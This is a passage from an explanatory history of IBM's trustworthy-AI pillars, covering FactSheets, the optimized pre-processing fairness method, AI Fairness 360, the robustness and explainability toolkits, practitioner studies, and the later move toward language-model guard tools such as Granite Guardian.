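The pillars can also conflict. For example, explaining to an honest applicant what would have got her the loan can also show a fraudster what to fake. Mojsilović wanted to strengthen all the pillars together, and in October 2018 she wrote that new techniques could explain opaque models "without compromising their accuracy". That is true of explanations added afterwards, since they don't change the model, but Varshney and Alemzadeh thought such explanations did not make a model inherently safe. Under the more modest FactSheets proposal, a supplier that has reduced bias would report how other performance measures changed, so that any trade-off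 is at least visible.

A more basic question is whether these are the right four. The 2019 revision of the FactSheets paper added an admission that scholars have no consensus on what makes people or algorithms trustworthy. Varshney later offered a partial answer in slides for IBM Research (2022). He lined up several scholars' lists of what makes a person or an AI trustworthy in roughly matching columns: competence, reliability, openness and concern for others. Beneath these he placed properties of AI systems, with accuracy under competence, fairness and robustness under reliability, and explainability and transparency under openness.

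The lists do look alike, although Varshney chose them and decided how to line them up. His table also shows that the pillars omit concern for others, the column where he put "social good". All four are in the two middle columns. The bank's model could be fair, explainable, robust and fully documented, and the bank could still use it to sell people loans they would be better off without.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejected the whole vocabulary of trust. Bryson (2018) argued in *AI & Global Governance* that trust is a relationship between peers, and that software is not a person's peer. In her view, nobody should need to trust an AI system, because developers can build it so that people can hold someone accountable for it. IBM seems not to have answered her directly. In practice the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since the fourth pillar was largely about accountability,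 but she would make accountability the main requirement rather than one of four.

The most serious practical objection is that suppliers would be reporting on themselves. Hind and colleagues wanted the declarations to be voluntary and expected competition and peer pressure to spread them, as happened with Energy Star labels on appliances. They knew that suppliers might choose flattering tests, so they proposed standardising the tests so precisely that nobody would need an outside laboratory. However, they said that most of those standards did not exist yet. They also allowed a supplier to answer "Proprietary".

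IBM had shown how this could go wrong a few months earlier, when it responded to Gender Shades with an error rate based only on its software's most confident predictions. The figure may have been accurate, but outsiders had to show how much it depended on the choice of test.

Hind and colleagues saw a place for outside certification, which American law already requires for children's products. They thought it would probably suit only regulated businesses, the public sector and the highest-stakes uses, and that imposing it too early might stifle a young industry. The invented bank is a regulated business, so even on their view it might need a certificate. Bowles expected something like the declarations to become mandatory soon. In *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency*, Rossi and Mojsilović continued to defend flexible tools such as FactSheets as a way for companies and policymakers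 to reach agreement. Filling in FactSheets was at least feasible. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) reported that IBM's researchers had made them for nearly two dozen models by June 2020.

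## How did the pillars enter IBM's software, products and policy?

IBM's researchers had a working method for reducing unfairness before anyone at the company called fairness a pillar. In December 2017, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* described how to edit a data set so that a model trained on it would discriminate less. Four of the paper's five authors, Dennis Wei, Bhanukiran Vinzamuri, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and Kush Varshney, were at IBM, and the fifth, Calmon, had moved to Harvard by then. The method can be traced from the paper into IBM's free software, and almost into a product.

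### Editing the data

Developers can make a model fairer by changing its training data, the way it learns, or its decisions afterwards. Calmon and colleagues chose to change the data because any kind of model can then be trained on it.

Suppose each of a bank's records has a protected attribute D, such as race, some other facts X, such as income, and an outcome Y, such as whether the person repaid. The method leaves D alone. For every combination of D, X and Y, it works out the probabilities with which to replace X and Y by new values, X̂ and Ŷ. It picks the probabilities that minimise

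Δ(p(X̂, Ŷ), p(X, Y)),

which measures how far the edited data as a whole have moved from the original. The edits have to satisfy two constraints. The first limits discrimination between any two groups d₁ and d₂, for each outcome y:

|p(Ŷ = y | d₁) / p(Ŷ = y | d₂) − 1| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.1, a group's rate of either outcome can't differ from another group's by more than about a tenth. The second constraint limits what happens to each person:

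E[δ((x, y), (X̂, Ŷ)) | D = d, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c.

Here δ is a penalty that the developer sets for each kind of edit, and c is the largest average penalty allowed for someone with that record. Without this constraint, the method could replace everyone's record with one drawn at random from the whole population. The data would then be perfectly fair and keep the same overall distribution, but each record would be unrelated to the person it was supposed to describe.

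In a preprint from April 2017, *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, four of the five authors tried this on about 5,000 criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica had published. They set a penalty of 10,000 for changing "did not reoffend" to "reoffended", and only 2 for the reverse. With ε at 0.1, the shares recorded as reoffending changed as follows:

| Group | Before | After |
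|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The men's figures fell to about a tenth above the lowest. To achieve this, the method relabeled roughly 19 of every 100 Black men in the data from reoffenders to non-reoffenders. That is defensible if the records mostly reflect whom the police chose to arrest, but otherwise the model learns something false. The researchers said explicitly that they were not commenting on the social questions.

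The December paper tested what happened when models learned from edited data. On 7,214 of ProPublica's records, deleting race made the models somewhat less discriminatory and barely less accurate, but a lot of discrimination remained because the remaining data was correlated with race. The new method brought discrimination close to the chosen limit. It reduced accuracy more than an older method did, but the differences were small. For one type of model, all the scores were between roughly 0.67 and 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On census data about income, the older method reduced discrimination only a little. Calmon and colleagues didn't claim that their method was better, since either method would give different results with different settings.

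The method would be harder for a bank to use than for a researcher, because the bank has to edit each new applicant's details too. That requires knowing the applicant's race, and the edits are partly random. The researchers acknowledged that letting a model use race might legally count as treating people differently because of their race. They argued that the purpose was to reduce unequal outcomes, but that argument might not satisfy a bank's lawyers.

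### AI Fairness 360

To run that comparison, Calmon and colleagues had to program the rival method themselves because they couldn't find code for it. In September 2018, IBM released a free toolkit, AI Fairness 360, to address this sort of problem. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes 71 ways of measuring bias and nine algorithms for reducing it, taken from eight published papers. One of the nine was the 2017 method by Calmon and colleagues. Within days of the release, an outside researcher offered to add his own group's algorithm.

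Bellamy and colleagues compared the nine methods on three public data sets, splitting each at random 25 times. On the census data, IBM's 2017 method made models noticeably fairer with little loss of accuracy. So did reweighing, a much simpler method from 2012 that gives some records more weight during training. An algorithm that reverses decisions near the line between yes and no improved fairness further but lost a lot of accuracy. Based on these tests, a developer had little reason to prefer IBM's more elaborate method to reweighing, unless they particularly wanted to limit how far each person's record changes.

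### The commercial service

On the day it released the toolkit, IBM also launched a paid cloud service, which it later called Watson OpenScale. According to VentureBeat, the service monitored a customer's models, including ones built with Amazon's or Microsoft's tools. It showed which factors had influenced a decision, looked for bias, recommended fixes such as adding data to balance the existing data, and reported on lineage. These features covered three of the four pillars that Mojsilović had announced a month earlier, but apparently not robustness against attack.

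Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, writing for IBM in 2020, said that putting its bias algorithms into OpenScale made IBM "the first vendor to address AI bias in a real product". That depends on what counts as a real product, since VentureBeat's launch-day report mentioned that Facebook had announced a bias-detection service in May and that Microsoft and Accenture had released similar tools. Moore and colleagues didn't name the algorithms that went into OpenScale, so it is unclear whether the 2017 method was among them. They called the free toolkit the "culmination" of the work, but the toolkit and the product came out together, so IBM more likely developed them side by side.

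### Tools for the other pillars

| Pillar | Tool | First public | Built by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | April 2018 | A largely separate IBM team |
| Fairness | AI Fairness 360 | September 2018 | Mojsilović and Varshney's group, with IBM's laboratories in India |
| Explainability | AI Explainability 360 | 2019 | Many of the same people |
| Lineage, or transparency | FactSheets | Proposed August 2018 | Many of the same people |

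The robustness tool came first, four months before Mojsilović announced the pillars. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a library of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Developers can use it to try to fool their own models before somebody else does, or to combine several defences. None of the paper's twelve authors is among the eighteen who wrote the AI Fairness 360 paper. Robustness therefore looks like existing work that Mojsilović and Varshney adopted as a pillar, which may help explain why the pillar was mostly about attackers, whereas Varshney had earlier worried about changed data.

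Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, presented a toolkit with eight methods of explaining models and two measures of how good an explanation is. At least nine of these researchers had also worked on AI Fairness 360. The paper also had a guide to choosing between explanation methods, including some that weren't in the toolkit.

FactSheets took the longest to become software because someone has to fill in each document. IBM announced them as a commercial feature in December 2020, more than two years after the proposal. *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022) describes IBM's seven-step procedure, which begins with finding out what the document's readers need to know.

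### The move to the Linux Foundation

By then the other three toolkits, for fairness, robustness and explainability, had been accepted by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. The technical committee of the foundation's AI branch voted to take them on 18 June 2020. Moore and colleagues hoped that outsiders would help develop them under the foundation's rules.

The vote was not quite an outside endorsement, because IBM had helped the foundation set up a Trusted AI Committee the year before, although more than ten organisations had joined the committee by 2020. The move did offer some protection against IBM losing interest.

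### What people did with the toolkits

AI Fairness 360 had been downloaded about 179,000 times by February 2022, less than half as often as Microsoft's equivalent, Fairlearn. Download counts don't measure how well people used it, so Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues observed practitioners trying to use fairness toolkits for their 2022 paper, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*.

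They asked professionals who had dealt with fairness problems, but had never used a toolkit, to build a model predicting which Portuguese pupils needed tutoring. Eleven completed an hour-long interview, in which they explored both toolkits and explained what they were doing. Nine assumed that the pupil's sex was a sensitive fact, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such facts. None of the seven considered whether the remaining facts might reveal the same information. Calmon and colleagues had warned about this mistake in 2017, and a toolkit containing their method didn't prevent it.

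Other problems came from the software's limits. Seven people had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category when they saw that the toolkits handled categories better. Most copied code straight from the examples, and only one tried to think through what the choice of fairness measure would mean for the pupils.

The test was small and slightly unfair, since eleven people had only half an hour to explore two toolkits. But Deng and colleagues also surveyed 56 practitioners, not all of whom answered every question, and found similar pressures. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, and 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest available fix.

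IBM already knew about some of this. Bellamy and colleagues had found that an early design of their web demo overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, because it made them choose a data set, protected attributes and measures at once. IBM also advised using the toolkit only for decisions about allocation or risk assessment where the protected attributes are well defined. Ten of the eleven interviewees wanted a toolkit that fitted into their existing work. IBM had tried to provide this in 2020 by making AI Fairness 360 compatible with scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. IBM seems not to have replied to the study itself.

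A different criticism concerned the 80% rule. An AI Fairness 360 tutorial on medical spending described a ratio within that limit as "typically desired" for predictions to be fair. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, objected that American courts don't decide discrimination cases this way. Courts consider which population is the right comparison, whether the difference is statistically significant, whether the business needed the practice, and whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

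The two tests can easily disagree. A firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women fails the 80% rule, but the difference could be luck. A firm that hires 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women passes, though that difference almost certainly isn't luck. Watkins and colleagues also found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, which deliberately doesn't suggest one, and then took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360. IBM's researchers should have anticipated this, because Michael Hind worked on both the toolkit and the original FactSheets proposal, which warned that there is no immutable 80% rule.

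Better documentation could fix that tutorial, but it would do less about the omissions that *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) found in 27 AI ethics toolkits from companies, universities and others. Many told developers to consult the people a system would affect, but few explained how to find those people or what to do if a manager disagreed with them. The toolkits mostly treated ethics as technical work for individual engineers. The bank's engineer could measure the gap in loan approvals accurately but have no authority to delay the launch.

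### Company policy and the fifth pillar

IBM gave that kind of authority to its internal AI Ethics Board, which reviews the company's AI policies and products. Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, and Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy officer, co-chaired the board.

IBM also adopted the pillars in its public policy and added privacy. IBM's *Pillars*, an undated web page, lists explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy as "fundamental properties". The page links to a website presenting the method for writing FactSheets that Richards and colleagues first described in June 2020, so its present form is probably no older than that. IBM researchers' lists from 2018 and 2019 did not include privacy. It probably became a pillar around 2020 or soon after.

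Privacy had been on Varshney's list in 2015, so the addition restored something the group had left out. It seems to have come from the policy side, because the page links privacy to the company's privacy portal and each of the other four pillars to a tool or method from IBM Research. The page also describes privacy and transparency in nearly the same words, as disclosing what data a company collects, how it uses and stores that data, and who has access.

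The policy definition of robustness is broader than the 2018 one. It includes handling "abnormalities in input" as well as attacks, so it partly covers a bank whose customers have changed.

### From predictions to language models

Mojsilović was still writing for IBM in mid-2020 and later moved to Google. Varshney stayed, and in 2024 IBM made him a Fellow for his work on AI governance. By November 2026 the team's page was titled *Trustworthy AI* and listed the same five properties as the policy. It included a technical note by Ian Molloy, who co-wrote the Robustness Toolbox, so the security researchers' work now appeared under the same heading as the others'.

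The page also listed uncertainty quantification, which means estimating how uncertain a model's outputs are. Varshney and six colleagues had released a toolkit for this in 2021. Uncertainty had been the concern of his 2016 safety paper, but none of the four pillars named it. Judging by their titles, none of the six 2026 publications on the page was mainly about fairness, and several were about language models or AI agents.

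IBM's newer tools reflect the same change. watsonx.governance continues the monitoring of OpenScale and the record-keeping of FactSheets, so it mainly continues the fairness and transparency pillars. Granite Guardian is a set of models that check what users ask a language model and what it answers. It checks for social bias, which continues the fairness pillar, and for attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which continues the robustness pillar. AI Steerability 360 keeps the old naming style, but it is a toolkit for changing how a language model behaves, which doesn't fit neatly under any pillar.

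Granite Guardian also checks whether an answer is supported by the documents the model was given. The 2018 pillars did not include a term for this risk. The hypothetical bank's model could wrongly predict that an applicant would default, but it could only choose between two answers. IBM's researchers treated accuracy as a basic need that came before trust. A language model answering the same applicant's questions could invent a lending rule, and could do so equally often for every group, without any attacker, and with complete records of how IBM had trained it.
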